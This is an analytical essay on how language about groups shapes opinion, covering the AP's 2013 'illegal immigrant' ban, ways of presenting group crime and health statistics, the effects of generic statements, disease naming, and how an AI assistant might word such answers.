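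The term was declining everywhere. Before the ban it appeared in about 25% of articles that mentioned immigrants, and afterwards in about 14%. An earlier version, Djourelova (2020), *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language*, reported a 28% fall at AP-reliant outlets relative to the others. Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023) shows that in daily newspapers nearly all of the extra decline came from AP stories, while the papers' own reporters hardly changed their wording. This was also true of right-leaning papers, so their readers got wording that their editors hadn't chosen.

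Djourelova measured opinions using an election survey of about 192,000 respondents in 2,143 counties. Where AP reliance was one standard deviation higher, support for increasing border security fell by 0.8 percentage points more after the ban, from a base of about 55%. That is roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Support also fell for letting the police question suspected unauthorised immigrants and for fining businesses that hire them. Views on granting legal status changed too little in any one year to be distinguished from chance. The people whose views changed were mostly self-described moderates and people in places with few immigrants, who presumably had less other information to rely on.

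Published estimates of the persuasion rate run from 1.9% to 4.4%, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 0.8 percentage points of the 55% who favoured more border security changed their minds, that is 1.5% of that group. Only 54% of respondents said they read a newspaper, so if all the change came from readers, the rate among them was about 2.7%. The calculation treats a moderate difference in AP reliance as full exposure, so it shows only that the published range is plausible.

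This evidence is better than the evidence from the Dresden newspaper's change of rule because it comes from hundreds of papers instead of one. Reliance on Reuters, which didn't change its language in 2013, had no such effect. Views on abortion, gay marriage and seven other subjects didn't change. The result also holds when comparing only counties in the same state and year, which makes Donald Trump's 2016 campaign a less likely explanation. In places with more than one major newspaper, the estimate is similar but too imprecise to rule out zero. The ban had no detectable effect on how people voted.

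The total effect may be larger than these comparisons suggest. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that attitudes also became less hostile in areas with many Facebook ties to the places the ban affected most, especially among people who got political information from social media. If the change spread through these ties, it also reached some of the counties that Djourelova treated as little affected, so the difference she measured understates the ban's total effect.

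### Experiments with a single reading

Results from survey experiments are more mixed. In November 2007, Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes, in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, asked 2,188 Americans about three immigration policies, and randomly varied whether the questions called the immigrants illegal, undocumented or unauthorised. The label made no significant difference to support for any of the three policies, except among immigrants and their children, who were more supportive of legalisation when the question used "illegal".

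Djourelova's appendix compares this result with other experiments. The effects below are changes in negative or restrictive views, relative to their average level under the harsher wording.

| Milder and harsher wording | Year | Effect | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "undocumented workers" / "illegal aliens" | 2010 | −10.6% | 11.5% |
| "undocumented immigrants" / "illegal immigrants" | 2011 | none | – |
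| "undocumented" or "unauthorized" / "illegal" | 2013 | none | – |
| "undocumented immigrant" / "illegal immigrant" | 2014 | −8.1% | 14.6% |
| "undocumented immigrants" / "illegal immigrants" | 2019 | −9.1% | 13.9% |
| "immigrants" / "illegal immigrants" | 2019 | −29.1% | 43.5% |
| "opportunity to become citizen" / "amnesty" | 2013 | −17.8% | 50.8% |

Two of the five experiments that swapped "undocumented" for "illegal" found no effect, which seems to conflict with the effect of the ban. But a survey respondent reads "undocumented" once, which wouldn't do much to counter years of reading "illegal." Merolla and colleagues counted the terms in seven large news outlets from 2007 to 2011 and found "illegal" in 96% of the stories about people without legal status. The AP's readers saw the change day after day, and their views took time to move. Djourelova found no clear effect on support for border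 security in the autumn 2013 survey, half a year after the ban, but found one in 2014 and a slightly larger one in 2017.

The experiments were also too small to detect an effect as small as Djourelova's, which was under one percentage point. With about 730 people per label, a survey would usually miss a difference of less than five points on a yes-or-no question.

But I think the most important difference, which people debating the ban tend to overlook, is that the AP's writers mostly didn't replace one label with another.

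Outlets that followed the AP usually left legal status out altogether. The AP's approved phrases, such as "living in the country illegally", replaced the dropped term only about a fifth of the time. The comparison in the table closest to what these outlets did is therefore "immigrants" against "illegal immigrants", which had by far the largest effect of any change in the name for the group.

Consistent with this, a YouGov poll found that 38% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of "illegal immigrants" and 39% of "undocumented immigrants", but only 22% of "immigrants". People seem to respond more to the fact of illegality than to which adjective describes it. They may also just be thinking of different people when they read "immigrants", since most immigrants are in the country legally.

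### The objection from neutrality

Conservatives objected to the ban at once. Judicial Watch's *Media Self-Censorship* called it "political correctness on steroids", and a reader in Texas told KJZZ that it was an attempt to control the debate by changing the vocabulary. Djourelova's results support this complaint. The AP presented the change as a matter of accuracy, but it shifted opinion in one political direction, including among readers of papers that had never agreed to it. Newspaper circulation didn't change, so few readers seem to have noticed or minded.

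Defenders of the ban can answer that the old term had been pushing opinion the other way for years. Some of the term's supporters admitted as much. In an editorial quoted by Merolla and colleagues, the conservative *Washington Times* objected that "undocumented immigrant" removes "a stigma that should rightly remain". If a word carries a stigma, a newsroom isn't neutral merely because it has always used that word.

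This reply answers the claim that the AP should have changed nothing, but it doesn't excuse leaving out legal status. Quillette complains that many publishers no longer mention it at all when they discuss immigration, and readers need that information in a story about deportation or work permits. The AP's written rule didn't require the omission, because "entered the country illegally" states the fact without making it a label for the person. A fair test of a replacement term is whether it tells readers everything the old one did, apart from the insult. "Living in the country illegally" passes that test, but plain "immigrant" fails it whenever legal status matters to the story.

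The AP also has critics on the left. *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power*, in Current Affairs, accuses it of having its own political line. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a stylebook is in the middle, since each side could be right about different entries.

### Which word an assistant should use

If a user asks an assistant, "How many illegals are there in the US?", the assistant could repeat the word, replace it without comment, or explain why it is offensive. Explaining is the worst choice, because the user wanted a number. A good answer just gives the current estimate of people "living in the country illegally." The same sentence could answer a user who had written "undocumented people."

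If the assistant copied each user's term, people on each side would keep reading their own side's vocabulary from a source they may take to be neutral, although copying would be more polite in a way and would avoid pushing everybody in the same direction. The assistant should use the user's term when it writes on the user's behalf. A candidate who says "illegal immigrants" should get a speech that uses that term, and so should an advocate who says "undocumented". Quotations and titles should keep their original wording. Slurs are a separate matter, which OpenAI's rule on hateful content already covers.

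The assistant should mention that a term is disputed if the user asks about the word or if the choice of word changes the answer. For example, some counts of "illegal immigrants" include people who crossed a border unlawfully and then applied for asylum, while others leave them out because they may be allowed to stay until their cases are decided. A note also helps a user who is about to publish something and may not know that readers will infer from the word which side he is on. One sentence is enough, and in most other conversations even that would be a distraction.

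An AI company's choice of default term matters more than one newspaper's. AP stories made up only about 2% of the average outlet's articles mentioning immigrants (4% at daily newspapers), yet changing their wording measurably affected opinion. Readers also saw other terms, because the *Los Angeles Times*, Reuters and the AP all had different rules. An assistant uses its default term unless someone asks for another, and people paste its sentences into emails, school essays and news copy. But most users rarely ask about immigration, and the AP's effect took more than a year of regular reading to appear. Nobody has run an equivalent study on an assistant.

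Since such a default may well move opinion, the company should at least publish it. A list of a few dozen contested terms would be enough, with the reason for each choice and the main objection to it, so that people who disagree know what to argue against. The company should also be slow to change the list. Bratton, discussing a question as minor as whether to put a space in "healthcare", says the AP's stylebook committee usually waits until the reasoning for a change is "overwhelming".

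## Stating a difference between groups in numbers

A user who asks whether people from one country commit more crime could get several true answers that leave very different impressions. Take a city with 900,000 people in group A and 100,000 in group B. In one year, 3,240 people from A and 600 from B commit a crime. An assistant could correctly reply with any of these:

- Group A accounts for 84% of offenders.
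- People in group B are 67% more likely to offend.
- Group B has 2.4 more offenders per 1,000 people than group A.
- People of the same age offend at the same rate in both groups.

The first answer makes A look worse, the second makes B look much worse, and the last suggests that the group is irrelevant.

### Shares, rates and ratios

Group A accounts for 84% of the offenders mainly because it makes up 90% of the population. A rate removes the effect of group size by dividing the number of offenders in a group by its number of members. The rate is 3.6 per 1,000 in group A and 6.0 per 1,000 in group B. If an assistant can find only a group's share of offenders, it should at least add the group's share of the population.

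The second and third answers compare the same two rates. Group B's rate of 6.0 per 1,000 is 67% higher than group A's 3.6 in relative terms, and 2.4 per 1,000 higher in absolute terms. For rare events, the relative difference sounds far more alarming. It also depends on which outcome the writer counts. If the assistant instead compares the people who didn't offend, 99.40% of group B and 99.64% of group A, the relative difference shrinks to about 0.2%, while the absolute difference is still 2.4 per 1,000.

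An absolute difference can also mislead on its own, because one more murder per 100,000 people may mean that the murder rate has doubled. The simplest fix is to give both rates, so that readers can work out the absolute and relative differences themselves.

"Most offenders are Xs" is also easy to confuse with "most Xs offend". Suppose police arrest 80 drug dealers around a station, and 60 of them come from one country. The city has 5,000 residents from that country. Then 75% of the arrested dealers come from there, but they make up at most 1.2% of those residents.

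*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) gives a medical example with the same structure. A disease affects 5% of people, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 450 of the 500 sick people test positive, and so do 475 of the 9,500 healthy ones. So 90% of sick people test positive, but only 49% of those who test positive are sick. An assistant can keep readers from confusing the two percentages by giving the counts, or by saying what each percentage is a percentage of.

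### When age accounts for the difference

The fourth answer is true because group B is younger. In both groups, young people offend at 10 per 1,000 and older people at 2 per 1,000.

| | Young | Older | Overall rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0 |

Statisticians adjust for age by calculating what each group's rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. In the whole city, 23% of people are young. With that mix, each group would have a rate of 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2 = 3.84 per 1,000, so the difference between them disappears.

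Whether to adjust depends on what the user wants to know. Someone planning youth services for a district where most people belong to group B needs the raw rate, because the extra offenders are real whatever their age, but someone who wonders whether people from group B are more inclined to crime needs the adjusted rate. The user who asked about nationality and crime should get both, with the raw rates first, since those are what the user asked about.

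Adjusting for the wrong thing can hide the difference the user asked about. Suppose that courts imprison 40% of defendants facing a serious charge and 10% of those facing a lesser one, regardless of group. But for the same conduct, prosecutors bring the serious charge against 50% of defendants from group B and only 20% from group A. Courts then imprison 25% of the defendants from B and 16% of those from A. An analyst who adjusts for the charge will find no difference and may wrongly conclude that the system treats the groups alike.

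A rough test for whether to adjust for a factor is whether what the user is asking about could have affected it. A prosecutor's bias can change the charge but not the defendant's age. The test also complicates the suggestion that an assistant should compare SAT scores by ethnicity among students whose parents had similar schooling. If the user wants to know the effect of past discrimination, the parents' education may be part of that effect, and adjusting for it would hide that part.

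If a gap between groups remains after adjustment, the measured factors don't fully explain it, but this doesn't prove anything about the nature of the group.

### How much two groups overlap

Comparing only the averages of two groups hides how similar most of their members are. Suppose test scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (bell curve) with the same standard deviation (a measure of spread), and the averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart. If one person is picked at random from each group, the higher group's score minus the lower group's follows a bell curve with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The person from the higher group scores higher with probability Φ(0.3 / 1.41) ≈ 0.58, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.

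If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group will have the higher score 58% of the time, only a little more than the 50% expected by chance. About 38% of the lower-scoring group score above the higher-scoring group's average.

The same small gap looks much bigger at the extremes. About 2.3% of the lower group score more than two standard deviations above that group's average, while 4.5% of the higher group do, almost twice the share. The mathematics scores from the 2013 SAT, which Bordalo and colleagues discuss, show a similar pattern. Men averaged 531 out of 800 and women 499, a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. A headline about the perfect scores would be accurate but would describe very few men or women.

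Crime figures that record only whether someone offended don't form such a curve. The equivalent information is how many people in the group didn't offend, which in group B is 994 out of every 1,000.

### Why readers exaggerate a true difference

Even if an assistant gives the right figure, its user may remember something more extreme. Bordalo and colleagues explain this with a model in which people who think about a group first recall whatever most distinguishes it from another group. The model measures how distinctive a trait *t* is of group *G*, compared with a reference group *−G*, by a ratio:

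R(t) = Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)

Here Pr(t | G) is the share of group *G* that has the trait. People give too much weight to traits with a high ratio. In one version of the model, the share they believe in is:

believed Pr(t | G) = Pr(t | G) × R(t)^θ / Σ [Pr(s | G) × R(s)^θ]

The sum runs over all possible traits *s*, so the believed shares add up to 100%. The number θ sets the strength of the distortion, and at θ = 0 people's beliefs are correct.

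In the invented city, R is 1.67 for offending in group B and just under 1 for not offending. With θ = 1, a value chosen only for illustration, people would believe that about 10 in 1,000 members of B offend, when the true figure is 6. They would believe that 2.2 in 1,000 members of A offend, when the true figure is 3.6. They would therefore think the rate in B is about 4.6 times the rate in A, when it is actually 1.67 times.

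The model predicts the worst errors when two groups are similar and differ mainly in a rare trait. For example, people think of Floridians as elderly because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65, though only about 17% of its residents are that old. The impression also depends on the comparison group. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans (about 10% are), but Catholic compared with the Scots.

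Bordalo and colleagues used pictures of T-shirts to test how a comparison group affects people's judgments. They showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys in the same mix of colours, while others saw boys in blue shirts instead of green, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. The share who wrongly named the less common colour as a group's most common one was 35% when the mixes were the same and 46% when they differed, although the girls' shirts were the same in both cases.

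Across four designs of this kind, with 741 participants, the effect was modest, at about nine percentage points, and went in the predicted direction in five of six samples. Beliefs about cartoon shirts are also very different from beliefs about immigrants. According to the economists' own review, many studies of real beliefs about race and sex found them roughly accurate, while others found that people exaggerate or underestimate the differences. An assistant therefore can't assume that every user will inflate a figure. But crime is rare in every group, and the economists' model predicts serious errors in that situation, so it makes sense to mention the people who don't offend as well as the difference between groups.

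### Sentences without a number

A generic statement is a sentence about a group with no quantity in it, such as "Xs are violent". People accept such a sentence as true of a smaller share of the group than they assume when they read it. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes and extends a 2010 experiment in which Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman demonstrated this with invented animals. Some participants read "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated how many lorches had them. Their average answer was about 95%. Others were told what share of lorches had purple feathers, such as 30%, and judged whether the same sentence was true. The shares at which they called it true averaged about 70%. Sentences with "most" produced no such gap.

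The 70% figure is an average of the levels at which participants accepted the sentence, not a threshold. The levels were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so a person who accepted the sentence from 50% upwards would score 70, and one who accepted it every time would score 50. Many participants must have accepted it at levels well below 70%.

Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 213 American adults, some of whom read about invented groups of people instead of animals. The gap was about as large for people as for animals. This is a little surprising, because in a separate test participants expected people in a group to vary more than animals of one kind. The generic wording seems to have overridden that expectation.

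*How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reports that people who hear that 25% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support affirmative action reject "Most Democrats support affirmative action" but accept "Democrats support affirmative action". Someone who hears only "Democrats support affirmative action" may well conclude that most do. Adding "many" or "most" helps little, because adults often misremember such sentences as generics, with no quantity stated. A number is safer, though the paper doesn't report whether people remember numbers any better.

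*Generics and Alternatives* proposes that a generic is acceptable to the extent that a trait is more common in the group than in the alternatives, measured by subtracting one rate from the other. The difference is 20 percentage points for the Democrats but only 0.24 points for offending in group B, so "Bs are criminals" should sound plainly wrong. However, people accept some generics about rare but dangerous traits, such as "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", even though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) confirmed in three experiments that danger makes generics more acceptable, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

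Generics also affect what people believe about the causes of a difference. In 2012 experiments by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, children and adults saw members of an invented people called Zarpies with odd habits, and heard either "Zarpies love to eat flowers" or "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers". Those who heard the generic version were more likely to think that Zarpies are born that way and can't be otherwise. When the researchers led parents to believe this about Zarpies, the parents used more generics about them when talking to their children.

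Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, dispute part of this. In their study of 240 American children, generics always made a trait seem more than accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds attributed it to upbringing. Older children attributed it to nature or upbringing depending on the kind of trait. It is therefore safer to say that generics make a trait seem typical of a group than that they make it seem inborn.

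Denying a stereotype with another generic may not help much. In one experiment that Rhodes and colleagues review, children heard two speakers disagree about whether Zarpies have striped hair. These children still came to see Zarpies as a fundamentally distinct kind of people, more so than children who heard the second speaker reply that only *this* Zarpie had striped hair. Adults pay more attention to a sentence's content, so the finding may not fully apply to an assistant's users. Even so, "No, Xs aren't violent" is a poor answer because it gives the user nothing to check. "About 6 in 1,000 committed a crime last year" answers the same question without describing everyone in the group.

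### Models turn findings into generics

An assistant may replace a carefully stated figure in its source with a generic. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. Among the models for which the paper breaks the changes down by type, the most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic.

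Few readers would object to some of these changes, such as "surgery is associated with" in place of "surgery was associated with", but others matter a lot. One paper reported that specific weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were having certain treatments. In Llama's version, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

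The study also shows how a relative figure can mislead. Peters and Chin-Yee write that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion. That can't be literally true, because 20% of the medical abstracts already contained one. With a simple prompt, 89% of Llama's summaries did, which is about four and a half times as many. The 39 is a ratio of odds, and the odds here are the number of texts with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the percentages. The same caution applies to the finding that models were "nearly five times more likely" than expert human writers to overgeneralise. An assistant that reports an odds ratio should convert it to percentages where it can.

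Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more overall. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. A general instruction in a model specification to be accurate about groups may therefore achieve little. A narrower instruction to keep the number, the year and the population studied seems more promising. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly suggest that developers have models report results in the past tense.

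A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), suggests one reason for the habit. It asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate findings from medicine and psychology. Both models rated generic findings as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a result, 64% of the people chose "This study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often because that wording seemed confident and easy to understand. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and neither study concerned crime or ethnicity, so a company would have to test its current model on summaries of group statistics.

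### What to attach to a figure

Newsroom rules on naming suspects offer little guidance on figures. The German Press Council lets a paper report a link between a group and a type of crime without requiring a rate or a comparison. The closest guidance is the American broadcasters' warning about a suspect's race as given by police at the scene. This warning also applies to rates. Police may have guessed the suspects' race, while the census asked residents to state their own, so the counts of suspects and residents may describe slightly different groups.

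An assistant should attach at least five things to any figure about a group:

- **Source:** who counted, and what they counted. Police suspects, convictions and answers to a survey can all pass for "crime".
- **Date:** the year or years covered. In a group of 2,000 people with 12 offenders in a normal year, one brawl involving six more would raise the rate by half, so small groups need several years.
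- **Denominator:** what the figure is a share of, such as all residents, all adults or all suspects.
- **Comparison:** the same figure for a named second group, and an adjusted one if age or something similar changes the meaning.
- **Spread:** how much the groups overlap, or how many members of the group the figure doesn't describe.

These take less space than the list suggests. For the invented city, an assistant could write:

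> Police recorded 6.0 suspects per 1,000 residents in group B in 2025, so about 994 in 1,000 weren't suspects. The rate in group A was 3.6 per 1,000. Group B is younger, and people of the same age had the same rate in both groups.

The example of a good answer about SAT scores in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives a source, a year and a comparison, but not the spread of scores. Replacing its sentence about causes with one on how far the groups' scores overlap would give the user more information.

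A user who asks for "just the numbers" can fairly expect the assistant to leave out theories about causes, but the assistant should keep the five items, because without them the user can't tell what the number means. Sometimes the assistant will have no number to give. If a user asks for a crime rate by ethnicity in a Danish police district that doesn't record ethnicity, the assistant should say that the district doesn't record it, and offer figures by citizenship or country of origin only if it labels them as such.

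## Reporting illness and health differences by group

In 1982 the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) named four groups at risk of a new disease, AIDS: gay men, heroin users, people with haemophilia and Haitians. Some of the popular press called them "the 4H Club", according to PBS. An illness figure can harm a group in the same way as a crime figure, because readers apply it to everyone in the group. But it can also prompt someone in the group to see a doctor in time, so leaving it out may do more harm.

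### Haitians and AIDS

Margaret Fischl, a doctor who found some of the first Haitian cases in Miami, says the CDC "didn't believe" at first that her patients had the same disease as gay men and drug users. The later listing of Haitians as a risk group had some medical value because it alerted other doctors to look for AIDS in Haitian patients.

The problem was how the CDC described the groups. Its 1983 text, reproduced by the Hemophilia Federation of America, listed homosexual men with multiple sexual partners, people who injected drugs, and Haitians, especially recent arrivals. Being Haitian doesn't expose someone to a virus the way having many partners or injecting drugs can. The CDC added that each group contained many people who probably had little risk, but the historian Blake Scott writes that these exceptions meant little to the public.

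Jean Pape, who has treated AIDS in Haiti since the epidemic began, told PBS that it "killed tourism" there. Haverkos (2019), an American doctor, recalled visiting a Haitian hospital with a health official named Krause. Haitian doctors asked Krause why the CDC had listed a whole nation and asked him to take Haitians off the list. Krause said he couldn't change it.

In March 1985 a CDC adviser, John Narkunas, said Haitians would remain a risk group until statistics proved otherwise, though the CDC still couldn't explain why recent immigrants had so many cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Reason Sought for Disease Among Island's People* also quoted Desgranges, a researcher whose early findings pointed to sexual contact rather than nationality. Patients' friends were more likely than their families to have the disease. The CDC stopped listing Haitians as a risk group the following month. According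 to POZ, a magazine about HIV, this followed mass protests.

The CDC could have written in 1983 that doctors had found a cluster of AIDS cases among recent Haitian immigrants and didn't yet know how the patients had caught the disease. A doctor would have learned just as much from that, and an employer would have had less reason to treat every Haitian as infected. When nobody knows the cause of a difference, a reporter or an AI assistant should say so in the same sentence that names the group.

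### Names for diseases

If the name of a disease includes a place or a people, everyone who mentions the disease repeats the link. In May 2015 the World Health Organization asked scientists, governments and the media to avoid such names for new human diseases. WHO (2015) gave "swine flu" and "Middle East Respiratory Syndrome" as names that had stigmatised communities or industries. It recommended names based on symptoms, with words such as "severe", "winter" or "juvenile" added once doctors know more. An NEJM infectious disease blog responded with *WHO Guidelines on Naming Diseases Are Well-Meaning, Sensible — But Kind of Boring* (2015).

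The rules apply to new diseases, and an established name is much harder to change. Scientists discovered monkeypox in 1958 in laboratory monkeys in Denmark, and the name remained even after they realised that people catch the virus from small mammals such as squirrels (Michigan Public, *In 2022, the name 'monkeypox' was nixed*, 2025). The name was therefore misleading about the animal source of the virus before anyone complained about its effect on people. On 28 November 2022 the WHO recommended "mpox", and CDC (2022) adopted it the same day.

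US agencies went back to calling mpox "monkeypox" in September 2025. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told Gizmodo that "monkeypox" is the name of the disease caused by the monkeypox virus. Gizmodo objected that nearly every other health agency calls the disease mpox, though the virus has kept its old name. An HHS page last reviewed in January 2026 still used "monkeypox." An assistant should say "mpox" and mention the older name once, because a patient may have a clinic leaflet that uses it.

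The WHO had its rules in place when Covid-19 appeared, and it chose a name that did not mention a country. The Asian American Journalists Association asked newsrooms early in 2020 to avoid geographic names for the virus. President Trump began writing "Chinese virus" on Twitter on 16 March.

Hswen and colleagues (2021) compared about 1.3 million hashtags from the weeks before and after that tweet. About half of those that appeared with #chinesevirus were anti-Asian, compared with a fifth of those with #covid19. But people who already disliked Asians were probably more likely to use #chinesevirus. Anti-Asian hashtags also increased more alongside #chinesevirus than alongside #covid19 after the tweet. This is better evidence, though much of the United States was shutting down in the same week.

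Darling-Hammond and colleagues (2020) analyzed results from an online test of how readily people think of Asian Americans as foreign. This bias had been declining for more than a decade but began to rise in March 2020, as phrases like "Chinese virus" spread in conservative media, and it rose more among conservatives. Such phrases could explain the timing of the rise, but fear of the pandemic itself could explain it almost as well.

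Surveys of Asian Americans show how common the hostility was. In *Racial Bias Beliefs Related to COVID-19*, 74% of 5,068 Asian American and Pacific Islander respondents said they had perceived racial bias in the previous six months. The survey, which ran from October 2020 to February 2021, didn't test whether the phrase contributed to that bias, and a respondent who was shouted at on a bus couldn't know whether the stranger would have kept quiet if politicians had said "Covid-19".

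A newsroom doesn't need proof of harm to drop "Chinese virus", because "Covid-19" identifies the disease more exactly. But people lose useful information if a reporter or an AI assistant avoids mentioning China at all. If a user asks where the pandemic began, the assistant should say that doctors first identified the disease in Wuhan.

### Race as a category in medicine

Health reporters take most of their figures from medical journals, which have their own rules. In 2021 the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, told researchers to state who classified the people in a study by race and why the study recorded it. It also told them not to treat race as a biological cause by default. In later reports, the US National Academies went further and asked researchers to consider whether they need race at all, or could instead measure what it stands in for, such as income, pollution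 or a particular gene.

When an assistant finds a figure on racial differences in health, it can check how and why race was recorded. A figure based on a hospital clerk's guess from patients' appearance is weaker than one based on what patients said. If a study recorded race only out of habit, the researchers may never have looked for the cause of a difference.

The AP's relevance test still works for individual patients. Race rarely needs to be mentioned in a profile of someone with diabetes, though it does in a story about unequal death rates. The AP's preference for saying that someone was "diagnosed with" a condition, rather than labeling the person by it, also carries over easily.

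Colon cancer shows why it matters to report the causes of a health difference. Reporters often write that Black Americans are 40% more likely to die of it than most other racial groups, an example from Madhusoodanan's article for a health journalists' association, *How journalists frame racial disparities in health can matter*. Black and white Americans have similar screening rates, according to *Testing the effects of segmented crowdsource-selected messages*, the January 2026 plan for a trial. But Black patients often don't get a timely follow-up after a stool test, and they receive lower-quality endoscopic care. A reader who isn't told this could easily attribute the difference in deaths to genes or skipped check-ups. These facts don't explain the whole 40%, but they are much more informative than a general remark about complex factors.

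Biology sometimes explains a health difference between groups. Sickle cell disease, for example, is inherited and more common among people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread. Those places include parts of India and Greece as well as much of Africa, so "Black" is only a rough guide to who carries the gene.

It would be wrong to give a genetic explanation for a health gap that comes from late follow-up appointments, even to protect a group from blame. *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities* (Peinado, Treiman and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on anorexia in which people blamed patients less when they read that the cause was genetic than when they read that it was social.

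### How people outside the group respond

Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment on publicising health gaps, reported in *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*. In the days before the 2020 election, they randomly gave each of 1,505 white American adults one of three short articles about Covid-19. The first didn't mention race. The second reported that infections and deaths were disproportionately high among minorities, and the third added that long-standing inequalities in health care had contributed to this. Participants then rated their fear of the disease, their empathy for vulnerable people, and their support for measures such as masks.

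| Article | Support for precautions (1–5) | Fear (1–5) | Empathy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of race | 4.29 | 2.79 | 5.88 |
| Disparities | 4.15 | 2.77 | 5.92 |
| Disparities and inequalities behind them | 4.05 | 2.66 | 5.77 |

Both articles about disparities lowered support for precautions, but only the one that explained the disparities also significantly lowered fear and empathy. This surprised the researchers, who had hoped that an explanation would help.

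The effects were small. The largest was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and average support stayed above 4 in every group. The effect on fear was no longer significant once the researchers took political views into account.

The analysis probably exaggerates the harm done by the explanation. The averages in the table are adjusted for how much participants knew about the causes of disparities. But the article with the explanation raised that knowledge by 0.25 points compared with the article that didn't mention race, so the adjustment can leave out part of its effect. In an earlier study of 498 white adults by the same team, each extra point of knowledge went with 0.30 points more support for precautions. If the knowledge caused that extra support, the article raised support by about 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 points by informing readers, and its overall effect was a fall of about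 0.17 points rather than 0.24.

Other researchers found that the response depended on the reader's racial attitudes. In *How information about race-based health disparities affects policy preferences*, Harell and Lieberman (2021) surveyed 3,961 American adults and told some of them that Black Americans were dying of Covid-19 at 2.5 times the white rate. White participants with warm feelings towards Black people then wanted the government to do more, while those with cold feelings wanted it to do less. Only about 15% of the white participants reported an unfavourable view of Black people, according to *Study reveals mixed reactions about Covid-19 health disparities* (Dizikes). Stephens-Dougan (2022) also found a negative response among racially prejudiced people in a representative sample of 591 white Americans.

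Two later results are more reassuring. Fox, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?*, showed 1,353 New York State residents one of two articles about who should get the first vaccines. The article that emphasised racial disparities and blamed racism for them made no difference to whether people intended to get vaccinated, including among white, Black and Hispanic participants and Trump voters. But only about 190 participants had voted for Trump, so the study could have missed a modest backlash among them. Vaccination also protects the person who gets it, so people may be less willing to give it up than to oppose a mask rule.

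The other result is that white participants showed no backlash to an explanation of the discrimination behind racial disparities in Covid-19. It comes from two experiments with about 9,500 adults in 2023 and 2024, reported in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black Americans Are More Concerned and More Willing to Take Action*. All participants read about the disparities, and some also read about the discrimination.

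That is mostly consistent with the experiment by Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues, where the articles with and without the explanation also didn't differ significantly from each other on any of the three outcomes. The clearest drop in support for precautions came from mentioning the disparity at all, which the larger experiments couldn't test because every participant read about it. An explanation therefore probably does little harm, and a reader who wants to know why the gap exists needs one.

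### How people inside the group respond

News of a health disparity is supposed to prompt the people who are worse off to get tested or treated. Nicholson, Kreuter and colleagues (2008), in *Unintended effects of emphasizing disparities in cancer communication to African-Americans*, gave 300 African-American adults one of four articles about deaths from colon cancer. The first called the disease an important problem for African Americans. The second reported that Black people's results were improving over time. The third said that Black people were doing worse than white people, and the fourth said that they were improving, but by less than white people.

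People who read a comparison felt worse and were less likely to want screening than those who read the other articles. The article about progress made people feel better and more inclined to be screened. People who say in a study that they want screening may not go for it, and their discouragement may not last. Still, the comparison didn't motivate readers more than the plainer versions did.

Madhusoodanan describes a review of 17 other experiments. In most of them, comparing racial groups made no significant difference to what people intended to do, and in some it made them less willing to act. Peinado and colleagues reviewed an experiment on gonorrhoea in which the message about progress was the most encouraging, but a message that said only that the disease affected Black people at a high rate did the most to make participants want a test. In another set of experiments, comparing Black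 and white people lowered white participants' sense of their own risk but didn't raise Black participants' sense of theirs.

Some evidence also suggests that the figures can help. Black participants in Harell and Lieberman's survey saw themselves as at greater risk after learning the death rates. *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?* (Dunham, Lieberman and Snell, 2016) reports some sign of the same effect in a survey of 1,946 people.

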